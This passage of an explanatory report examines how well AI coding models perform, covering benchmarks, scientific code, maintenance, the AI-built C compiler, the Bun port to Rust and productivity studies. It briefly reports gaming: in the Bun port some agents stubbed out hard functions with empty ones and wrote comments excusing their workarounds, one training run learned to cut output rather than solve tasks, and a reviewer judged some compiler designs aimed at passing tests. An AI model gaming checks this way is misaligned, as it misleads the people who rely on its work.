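| o1-ioi | 1807 alone, 2214 with the search strategy | 213 points | 362.14 points |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 points | |

The gold threshold was about 360 points. The specialist model, o1-ioi, passed it only with 200 times the permitted number of submissions, while o3 passed it within the limit. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live contest, where it scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. It tested o3 after the contest and checked that the problems were not in the model's training data.

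Specialising clearly helped o1. The extra training added 134 rating points, and the search strategy added another 407. But o3 then scored 510 points higher than that without either. It had also learned some of the engineers' techniques through training. When it couldn't easily check an answer, it often tested its program against a slow, simple one, as human contestants do, although nobody had designed that step for it.

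Scale probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI used far more computation to train o3 than o1, and the version of o3 that took the olympiad test also had newer training data. OpenAI did not train o3 on programming alone, so the comparison can't show whether a specialist trained with as much computation would have done better still. It does show that a specialist's lead over general models can disappear with the next generation, so developers have good reason not to put too much effort into hand-made strategies.

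o3's reinforcement learning included writing and running code, so the model did not learn programming only from other subjects. It is "general" in the sense that programming was one of many skills in its training and nobody prepared it for one particular contest. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has made the same claim about its later contest systems. The claim is the company's own, and it does not rule out extensive training on programming in general.

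### Coding models on sale

Owners of contest systems can spend as much as they like to run them, but companies sell most coding models to people who care about price. Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash is one example. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 138 billion weights for the August version, which uses 5 billion of them for any one token. People sometimes give the smaller number as the model's total size. Using fewer weights at a time makes a model faster and cheaper to run.

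Microsoft specialised MAI-Code-1-Flash late in its training. According to the *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), Microsoft started with a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model whose pretraining text included web pages and books as well as code. It then added about 2 million artificial agent tasks and reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments. It also trained the model inside the harness of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant in which customers use it.

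The model card compares it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model from Anthropic. These are Microsoft's own figures:

| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens used by Microsoft's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 60% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 6% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 11% fewer |
| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 14% fewer |

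Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) advertises "up to 60% fewer tokens", but this is true on only one of four benchmarks. The results reported for its rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, have also changed. The August model card raises Haiku's score on SWE-bench Verified to 69.8%, which cuts the June model's lead from 5 points to less than 2, and lowers Haiku's token use from 27,300 to 20,900. The August version of Microsoft's model leads GPT-5.4 mini, another small general model, by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2 points on Terminal Bench 2.1.

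Both models ran in the Copilot harness, but only Microsoft's had trained in it. That is the right comparison for a Copilot customer, but it may understate what the other model can do elsewhere. Harnesses and settings affect scores a great deal. GPT-5.4 mini scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Microsoft's test and 46.8% in the experiment with disguised projects described earlier.

MAI-Code-1-Flash's score of 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro is far below the best score, which had reached 80.3% by July 2026. The benchmark is faulty, but its faults can't plausibly explain a gap that large. GitHub (2026) calls MAI-Code-1-Flash a "small-tier" model suited to lightweight work, and GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026) recommends it where speed and efficiency matter most.

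A lower price could still make a machine much cheaper than people, but only if running it accounts for a large part of the total cost. In the earlier example of the delivery firm, a run cost $60 and checking the result cost $400. Cutting the run's cost by 60% would save $36 of the $460 total, or about 8%. A more capable model that halved the cost of checking would save $200.

OpenAI's first Codex was a language model trained for code, and it powered GitHub Copilot. The name now also refers to a specialist harness, which researchers use to run general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and even models from other companies. This suggests that much of what makes a product a "coding" product can be outside the model.

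### Software is about something

A programmer who knows a language perfectly can still write a bad program if they don't understand its subject. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 119 tasks from 98 scientific codebases in 20 fields, from chemistry to geophysics.

One task concerns bedtools, a program that compares regions of a genome with a database. The program stopped reading the database when it ran out of regions to look up. This made the result of a statistical test wrong, because the test depends on how many entries the whole database contains. Stopping early would be a sensible way to save time in most software, so somebody who didn't know what the test needs could read the code carefully and miss the error.

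The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 47.9% of the tasks. It averaged 96.6% on the tests it had access to, so a user relying on those tests would have mistaken most of its failures for successes.

Xu and colleagues classified 639 failures by hand across all eight agents. The largest group, 33%, were repairs that were correct in one place but incomplete elsewhere, which is an ordinary software problem. About 28% of failures came from missing or mistaken scientific knowledge, and another 24% came from agents that handled the given case but did not extend the same principle to other conditions. For Claude Opus 5, however, missing knowledge was the most common cause, accounting for 24 of 58 classified failures.

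Written scientific guidance did not clearly improve the agents' results. On 91 of the tasks, the researchers compared agents with and without extra guidance, such as equations, expected properties and extracts from papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks with the guidance and 15 without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without it. Chance could account for either difference, so the experiment is inconclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that a company can make up for narrow training by giving the agent the missing knowledge in writing. In some cases GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have relied too heavily on the guidance and stopped looking for other causes.

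The agents did better in a second set of tests, though the knowledge they lacked there was of a different kind. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, gave 15 agents an hour each on 85 difficult tasks from five codebases that simulate systems such as stars, plasmas and oceans. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored highest at 67.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 64.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. The order of the top three is uncertain because Fable 5.1 made only one attempt at each task.

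Geng and colleagues then looked at why Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra failed. In 71% and 65% of the failures respectively, the agent had written plausible code that didn't follow a convention of that particular codebase. On one task, both models wrote a working routine to set the length of a simulation's time step but left out a rule about when to keep the previous value. (A reviewer working with an AI model made these classifications, and no scientist certified them.)

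Knowing more physics or programming would not necessarily have supplied that rule. Broad training helps with published knowledge, but it can't help much with a decision that a few developers made years ago and never wrote down. The argument for breadth is therefore weaker here than it first appears.

In other failures, agents reacted to how the code looked. On three tasks involving a program that simulates gases in space, agents wrongly replaced a natural logarithm with a base-10 one nine times, in a routine unrelated to the fault. The real faults were in a minimum temperature and two physical constants.

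Neither benchmark tested human programmers. Most of them would find the tasks hard too, since few people know both plasma physics and software engineering well. A broadly trained model might beat the average programmer by a wide margin on scientific software but still do worse than the scientists who maintain it. Narrower training would reduce the model's range, which is one of its clearest advantages.

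### Transfer between code and other skills

Broad training matters less if programming skill carries over to other subjects, and some evidence suggests that it does. In the Absolute Zero experiments described earlier, practice on small Python tasks raised a model's average score by 5 points on coding and by 15 points on mathematics, which it had not practised.

Geng and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. They trained three models, with 4, 9 and 72 billion weights, on records of GPT-5.6 Sol repairing scientific code. They then screened the models on 33 benchmark tests of code, reasoning and knowledge, and highlighted 15 comparisons in which the score rose by at least 3 points. With so many comparisons and as few as 20 questions in some, a number of these gains would appear by luck, so the researchers checked a selection on new questions:

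| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting words in alphabetical order | 9 billion weights | 27.2% | 63.2% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 4 billion weights | 92.8% | 98.4% |
| Detecting faulty code | 4 billion weights | 45.9% | 52.9% |
| Correcting faulty code | 9 billion weights | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Fixing short Python functions | 9 billion weights | 86.1% | 77.8% |

The gain in sorting words is too large to be chance, though part of it may reflect neater answers rather than better reasoning. The decline in fixing Python functions was measured on only 36 problems and could easily be chance. An apparent gain in repairing C++ programs disappeared when the researchers checked it. Training on one kind of code evidently doesn't improve every other kind of programming.

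Transfer between programming and other subjects is hard to isolate. OpenAI found that o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, and took this as a sign that better reasoning helps with real software. That seems likely, but o3's training included programming, so the gain may not have come from other subjects. Microsoft reports that its coding model also beats Claude Haiku 4.5 at mathematics and science, with 92.5% against 83.3% on one mathematics competition. But the model was trained as a general reasoning model before it specialised, so this isn't evidence of transfer either. Testing the same model before and after its coding practice would be much more informative.

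A much narrower form of specialisation may be the most useful to employers. Geng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model with only 4 billion weights on 85 repair tasks from a single plasma simulation program. On 14 unseen repair tasks from the same program, its average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a second program, an ocean simulation, it rose from 0.29 to 0.57. In the self-play experiments described earlier, practising on 23 particular codebases brought no advantage over practising on others, so this result is more encouraging for the company with an old payroll system.

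In one training run, attempts that ran out of time or space earned no reward, and the model learned to write less at each step instead of solving the problem. Its average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then collapsed to 0.08. The researchers fixed this by not training on attempts that the limits had cut short.

The tasks were also easier than real maintenance, because the instructions specified the file and line of the fault and the kind of change to make. An engineer who has maintained a payroll system for ten years is valuable largely because they can locate faults in it.

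## Unstated requirements, maintenance and large projects

An engineer who has maintained a payroll system for ten years knows why it pays one group of staff a day early, and which odd-looking report the accountants need. Most of this isn't written down, so a model can't read it.

### Why much software has no complete score

Suppose a dentist wants a program that lets patients book appointments online. The developer writes tests to check that two patients can't take the same slot and that nobody can book a Sunday, and the program passes. A month later, the dentist notices that people who need a root canal are booking ten-minute check-ups. Her receptionist used to ask callers what was wrong, so the problem had never come up. The program needed to ask patients the same question from the start, but the dentist only realized this once they were using it.

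Tests also check only a sample of what a program does. If a fault affects one booking in 10,000, 500 randomly chosen test bookings have about a 5% chance of finding it. A good tester does better by choosing awkward cases, such as the night the clocks change, but can only choose cases they think of.

A year later the dentist opens a second practice. Adding the new location might take a day if one part of the program handles the diary, or a month if forty parts each assume there is only one diary. Both versions could have passed the same tests at release.

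### Essential difficulty and theory building

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulty of software into two kinds in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as slow computers and clumsy programming languages. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself and includes deciding exactly what to build and making many ideas fit together. Brooks thought better tools had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, and predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

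Brooks's argument is partly arithmetic. If a is the accidental share of the effort, a tool that removes that whole share makes programmers 1/(1 − a) times as productive. If a is 50%, they become twice as productive. A tenfold gain requires a to be at least 90%, and he doubted that it was that high.

In *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, Shore makes a similar argument about AlphaCode, an early DeepMind system for programming contests. He thinks the core of a programmer's job is working out what people want and expressing it clearly, in a form that is easy to change later. He considers the algorithms and mathematics that AlphaCode could do a very small part of the work.

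Brooks's limit applies only to a tool that leaves the essential work to people, and a coding model need not do that. A model trained on many booking systems might well check with the dentist whether some appointments need longer slots, which an inexperienced developer might not think to do. It could build her five prototypes in an afternoon. Brooks recommended prototypes because he thought clients could not say precisely what they wanted until they had tried one.

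But questions help only if the user knows the answer, and prototypes help only if somebody uses them realistically. The dentist might have tried all five prototypes without thinking of root canals. If the problem appears only after a month of real bookings, a faster programmer still has to wait a month to find it.

Peter Naur's 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that code and documents express only part of it. People who have the theory can explain why each part of the program is the way it is, and can see how a new demand fits the existing structure. Naur described a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The team had the full code and documentation, and advice from the original developers. Yet it proposed additions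 that would have ruined the design, while the original developers saw at once how to use features the compiler already had.

A model can read an entire codebase in minutes, along with every old bug report and discussion. On Naur's account this is not enough, because his second team had read the code too. The scientific software tests described earlier give him some support, since agents often failed them by missing a convention particular to one codebase. However, when everyone who understood a program has left, the alternative to a model is a new employee who reads far more slowly, and the model's advantage could be very large.

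### Agents extending their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a codebase that people designed, so the agent never has to build on its own early decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires this in 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not its previous conversation. It never sees the tests, and the specification describes only the program's outward behaviour.

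One problem is to build a code search tool. The first stage covers only Python files. Later stages add two more languages, then searches based on code structure, then automatic corrections, then three further languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into many parts of its first version has to rewrite much of it later.

The researchers score each stage in three ways. The core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example. An "isolated" pass also requires the right response to errors and to cases the specification doesn't mention. A "strict" pass requires all of this and passing every test from earlier stages.

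In an early-2026 run on 20 of the problems, Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 53.8% of stages but managed an isolated pass at only 21.5%. The full set gives a similar picture, and Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* adds newer models:

| | Core tests | Isolated | Strict | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
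| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Average of 473 human projects | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra strictly solved 32 of the 196 stages, only three more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's contest system beat every AtCoder finalist in the months between those two models, so performance on these stages has improved far more slowly than performance in contests.

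Strict scores are low partly because the standard is severe. GPT-5.3 Codex failed the last stage of a problem about electronic circuits despite passing 554 of 557 tests. A good programmer who couldn't see the tests would probably miss a few too. The researchers checked that every problem was solvable in principle but did not have programmers attempt the benchmark. The results therefore show that agents rarely finish such work unaided, but they don't show that people would do better.

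Some of the failures are familiar from ordinary maintenance, where a maintainer wants a change to meet the new requirement without breaking what already works. In a problem about scheduling backups, GPT-5.3 Codex correctly enforced a new rule about where backups should go, but it broke 28 tests from earlier stages because older schedules didn't name a destination. Opus 4.6 kept the old schedules working but missed the new rule entirely.

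The last two columns of the table measure the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function f gets a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

CC, or cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function, and is roughly one more than the number of points where the function branches. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 12, and four functions of 25 lines each, each with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the others 15 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. That is close to the average of 0.68 for the agents in the original study.

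Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects' histories. Orlanski gives an example of code decay from the circuits problem, where Opus 4.6 wrote the same sorting routine four times. One copy was a general version that it used nine times elsewhere, but it never replaced the other three with it.

The human projects are a rough comparison, since they are public software that people chose to maintain, while the agents wrote new programs and were told only to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, lower than the human average, but the number of stages it strictly passed also fell, from 29 to 18. If messy code had been the main reason for failures at later stages, cleaner code should have helped. Perhaps three to eight stages are too few for poor structure to cause problems,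 or perhaps these measures don't capture what makes code hard to change. GPT-6 Astra's code is already less verbose than the average human project, yet its strict score is only 16.3%.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The people who maintain a project can also judge the quality of a patch, or proposed code change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

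Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Models' scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic scores.

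Some rejected patches broke other code or did not fix the reported bug. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The more serious faults were less common in newer models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly rose, but many more attempts failed only on code quality.

METR does not claim that the models could not do better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Someone could also tell a model to follow the project's conventions. The finding is mainly a reason not to treat a benchmark score as the share of real bugs that a model can resolve by itself.

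Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives results for newer models. The benchmark has a basic solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" one, which also takes account of a judge's view of the design:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

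GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic measure but last on the tasteful rate, so a company that chose a model on test results alone could easily pick the one whose code its engineers would least like to maintain. However, judgements of taste are noisy. METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, so the tasteful rate probably understates how much of the code is usable.

### The C compiler

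Two large projects from 2026 show how much AI can build when it has a very good specification. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the first, in which Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C programming language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

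Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a short description of what he wanted, including a few design decisions. Existing software served as the specification for everything else. The agents had test suites that people had written for other compilers, open-source programs that a working compiler should be able to build, and GCC, an established C compiler, to show the correct result.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the system around the agents. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, worked on it, merged its changes with the others', and started again in a fresh session. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. When the agents moved on to Linux, which either worked as a whole or didn't, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

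Carlini himself, rather than the agents, solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test program could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. Halving the suspect files each time finds one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. With this method, each agent could look for a different bug.

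The finished compiler still calls GCC for one early step in booting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that step takes up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Even with all its optimisations turned off, GCC produces more efficient programs. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks, but he could not fix several of the remaining faults despite trying hard.

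Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the main rival to the GCC compiler, reviewed the released code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He compares the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and calls it a real milestone because the agents kept a large design coherent. But he finds nothing new in it. Some of its design choices seem to him aimed at passing tests, and he expects it to work poorly on code unlike that in its test suite. He thinks the compiler's bug reports support this.

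Carlini says the project cost a fraction of what he would have needed to do it himself. The AI may well beat one expert starting from nothing by a wide margin in time and cost, but the best human-written compilers are still far better in quality. They have had decades of work, so this is a hard standard, but a user choosing a compiler would apply it. The limits may also not last, since Opus 4.6 came just one version after Opus 4.5, which could not produce a compiler that handled any large project.

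### The port of Bun

The second project replaced software that many people already depended on. Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in a language called Zig. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

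In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days that May. The specification was more complete than Carlini's because the old program's behavior fully defined what the new one should do. Bun's tests also contain about a million checks, and they worked on the new version without changes because they are written in TypeScript, not Zig.

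Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows then did the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One copy wrote each change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. In one case they found code that freed memory that another part of the program was still using, the kind of bug the port was meant to prevent.

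The first full translation did not compile. After the agents had rearranged the code into separate packages, it produced about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He noticed that they were also writing long comments to excuse their workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject any change that needed a paragraph of justification. He generally fixed problems by changing the instructions instead of editing the code by hand. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by the end the full suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

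Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code a month later and found signs of the new version. Bun's latest numbered release at that point still dated from May, before the port. A month of use in a popular product, with few people noticing the change, is good evidence that the port works but weak evidence of how easy it will be to maintain. Sumner deliberately kept the new code close to the old, and some of it still uses Rust's "unsafe" mode, where the compiler's checks on memory are weaker. He plans to clean it up gradually.

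Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts the AI's cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, roughly a year's base salary for one software engineer at a mid-tier American company. On these figures, the AI was about 33 times as fast and cost about a third as much. Sumner works for Anthropic, and his estimate is unlikely to be tested. But even if it is several times too high, no human team could have closed the gap with modest extra time or money. This is probably the clearest case so far of a wide margin on a large, real software project.

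But the conditions were unusual. Gergely says repeating it requires a very thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase well. In Naur's terms, the person with the theory was in charge throughout. The port kept the design he and his team had already worked out, so nobody had to discover what users wanted from Bun. The dentist has no earlier booking program to copy, so the same method would not have uncovered the issue with root canals.

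### Time horizons

It would be a mistake to conclude from the Bun port that a model can now do any task that takes people years. METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time, measures something closer to what a model can do on one self-contained task. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

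P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with an h of 10 hours and a b of 0.86, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, about the ratio METR found in its original 2025 study. If a model is said to "do ten-hour tasks" because its 50% horizon is ten hours, it will fail about half of them. Even at the 80% horizon, one task in five fails, which would be unacceptable for a payroll system if nobody checked the result.

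Good checks change what these percentages mean. Suppose each of Bun's 1,448 files had been an independent task with an 80% chance of success. The chance of getting every file right at the first attempt would be practically zero. But if the tests caught every failure and the agents simply tried again, they would need about 1,810 attempts on average, or 2,896 if the success rate were only 50%. With a reliable check, lower reliability makes a project more expensive. Without one, it leaves faults in the finished program. (Real files depend on one another, and the remaining faults are often in how they fit together.)

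The horizons of the strongest 2026 models are very uncertain, because those models succeed at most of METR's tasks and few are long enough to test their limits. Suppose the set had only six long tasks, each taking a person 20 hours. If a model passed three of them, its 50% horizon would be about 20 hours. With the same steepness as before, passing two would put it at about 9 hours and passing four at about 45, so one lucky or unlucky run can double or halve the estimate. Long tasks are also expensive to time, so some of the human times are estimates.

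METR scores most of these tasks automatically, too. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept the model's code, as METR's own study of patches shows.

### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification avoids one weakness of testing, because a proof covers every possible input. A programmer states in precise logic what the code must do, and somebody writes a proof that it does so. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. For the `first_digit` function from earlier sections, the specification might say that for any whole number n above zero, the result d is between 1 and 9, and that for some k

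d × 10^k ≤ n < (d + 1) × 10^k

For 472, d is 4 and k is 2, since 472 lies between 400 and 500. The faulty version that returns 10 for 10 could never pass, even if nobody thought to test 10.

Proving software correct can make it very reliable, but the proof can take a lot of work. CompCert is a C compiler whose central parts have been proved correct. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs reported hundreds of bugs in GCC, LLVM and others, but found no wrong translations in the verified parts of CompCert in six years of computing time. The proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years.

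Formal verification is a promising area for AI to surpass people, because the proof checker rejects any false proof. A model can make thousands of attempts and train on the results without the gaps that tests leave. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave general models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, which requires more of the proof to be written out. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones can probably do better, but most of the problems were much smaller than a compiler.

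The specification is still the weak point. The one above doesn't mention negative numbers, so the proof would hold whatever the function returned for −472. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, somebody has to check that the specification describes what people wanted. Checking the specification is easier than checking the whole program when the requirement is short, as with sorting a list. For a booking system, the specification could be nearly as long as the code, and the dentist could not read it.

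Even for Bun, where the old Zig program showed the correct behavior in nearly every case, proving that the port behaved exactly like it would have been the wrong goal, because the port was meant to stop the Zig version's crashes.

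## From faster coding to finished software

Unlike the Bun port, most projects have no existing program to copy, so people still have to agree on what to build and check the result. That takes time no matter how quickly the code is written. A model could therefore write code far faster than any programmer without getting better software to users much sooner.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl presented an argument about the limits of speeding up one part of a system. If coding takes up a share p of the time needed to deliver software, and coding becomes s times as fast, then delivery becomes faster by a factor of

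1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a feature takes ten working days to deliver. Coding takes four of those days, and agreeing what to build, reviewing the code and releasing it take the other six. A model that codes ten times as fast cuts the four days to 0.4, so the feature takes 6.4 days and delivery is 1.56 times as fast. If coding took no time, the feature would still take six days, so faster coding alone can never make delivery more than 1.67 times as fast. Brooks's argument about accidental difficulty used the same arithmetic.

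The share of time spent coding varies a lot between projects. Dubach (2026) puts it at 25% to 35%, in which case instant coding would make delivery only 1.33 to 1.54 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the team does the same work as before, but people usually want more of something when it becomes easier to produce. If the team above kept spending four days in ten on coding, it would produce code that used to take 40 days. With the six days of other work, it would do 46 days' worth of work in ten days, 4.6 times as much as before. That figure is too high because it assumes that the additional code is as valuable as the old code and that reviewing it takes no extra time.

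METR (2026) tried to allow for this by asking 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, instead of how much time it saved. Time saved can overstate the benefit, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that they might never have built otherwise. The median estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR warns of reasons to doubt the size of these self-reported gains.

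### METR's trials

An earlier METR trial is one such reason. In early 2025, METR took 246 tasks from the to-do lists of 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet, as Dubach notes, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

That result was never a good guide to programming in general, because the developers were working on projects they already knew very well. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* describes three earlier experiments inside companies, with 4,867 developers in total, in which even an early autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. The 2025 trial is also out of date, because the tools have improved a lot since then.

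METR began a follow-up in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

But METR considers these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

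In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to an hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial shows no saving.

Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data is only very weak evidence of how much.

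METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven of its own staff using Claude Code. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR treats these as a loose upper limit, since someone who finishes some tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can avoid METR's recruitment problem by studying a company where people use AI as they like. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main code.

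Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none that month, rose 2.31-fold.

Other changes at the company may have caused some of this. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains from adopting AI of only 14% and 18%. Either result could be due to chance, though these methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

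The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not measure how much the additional code achieved.

The gain was also uneven. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. The result still makes it less likely that AI will soon transform the maintenance of old software, such as a twenty-year-old payroll system.

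The company's reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The company turned to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
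| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the number without human review must have grown roughly ninefold.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out a slow decline, because people usually undo a change after they notice a fault, and code that will be hard to modify in two years shows no fault yet.

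The company was also an unusually favourable case. It put no limit on AI spending, and the average monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

### From code to releases

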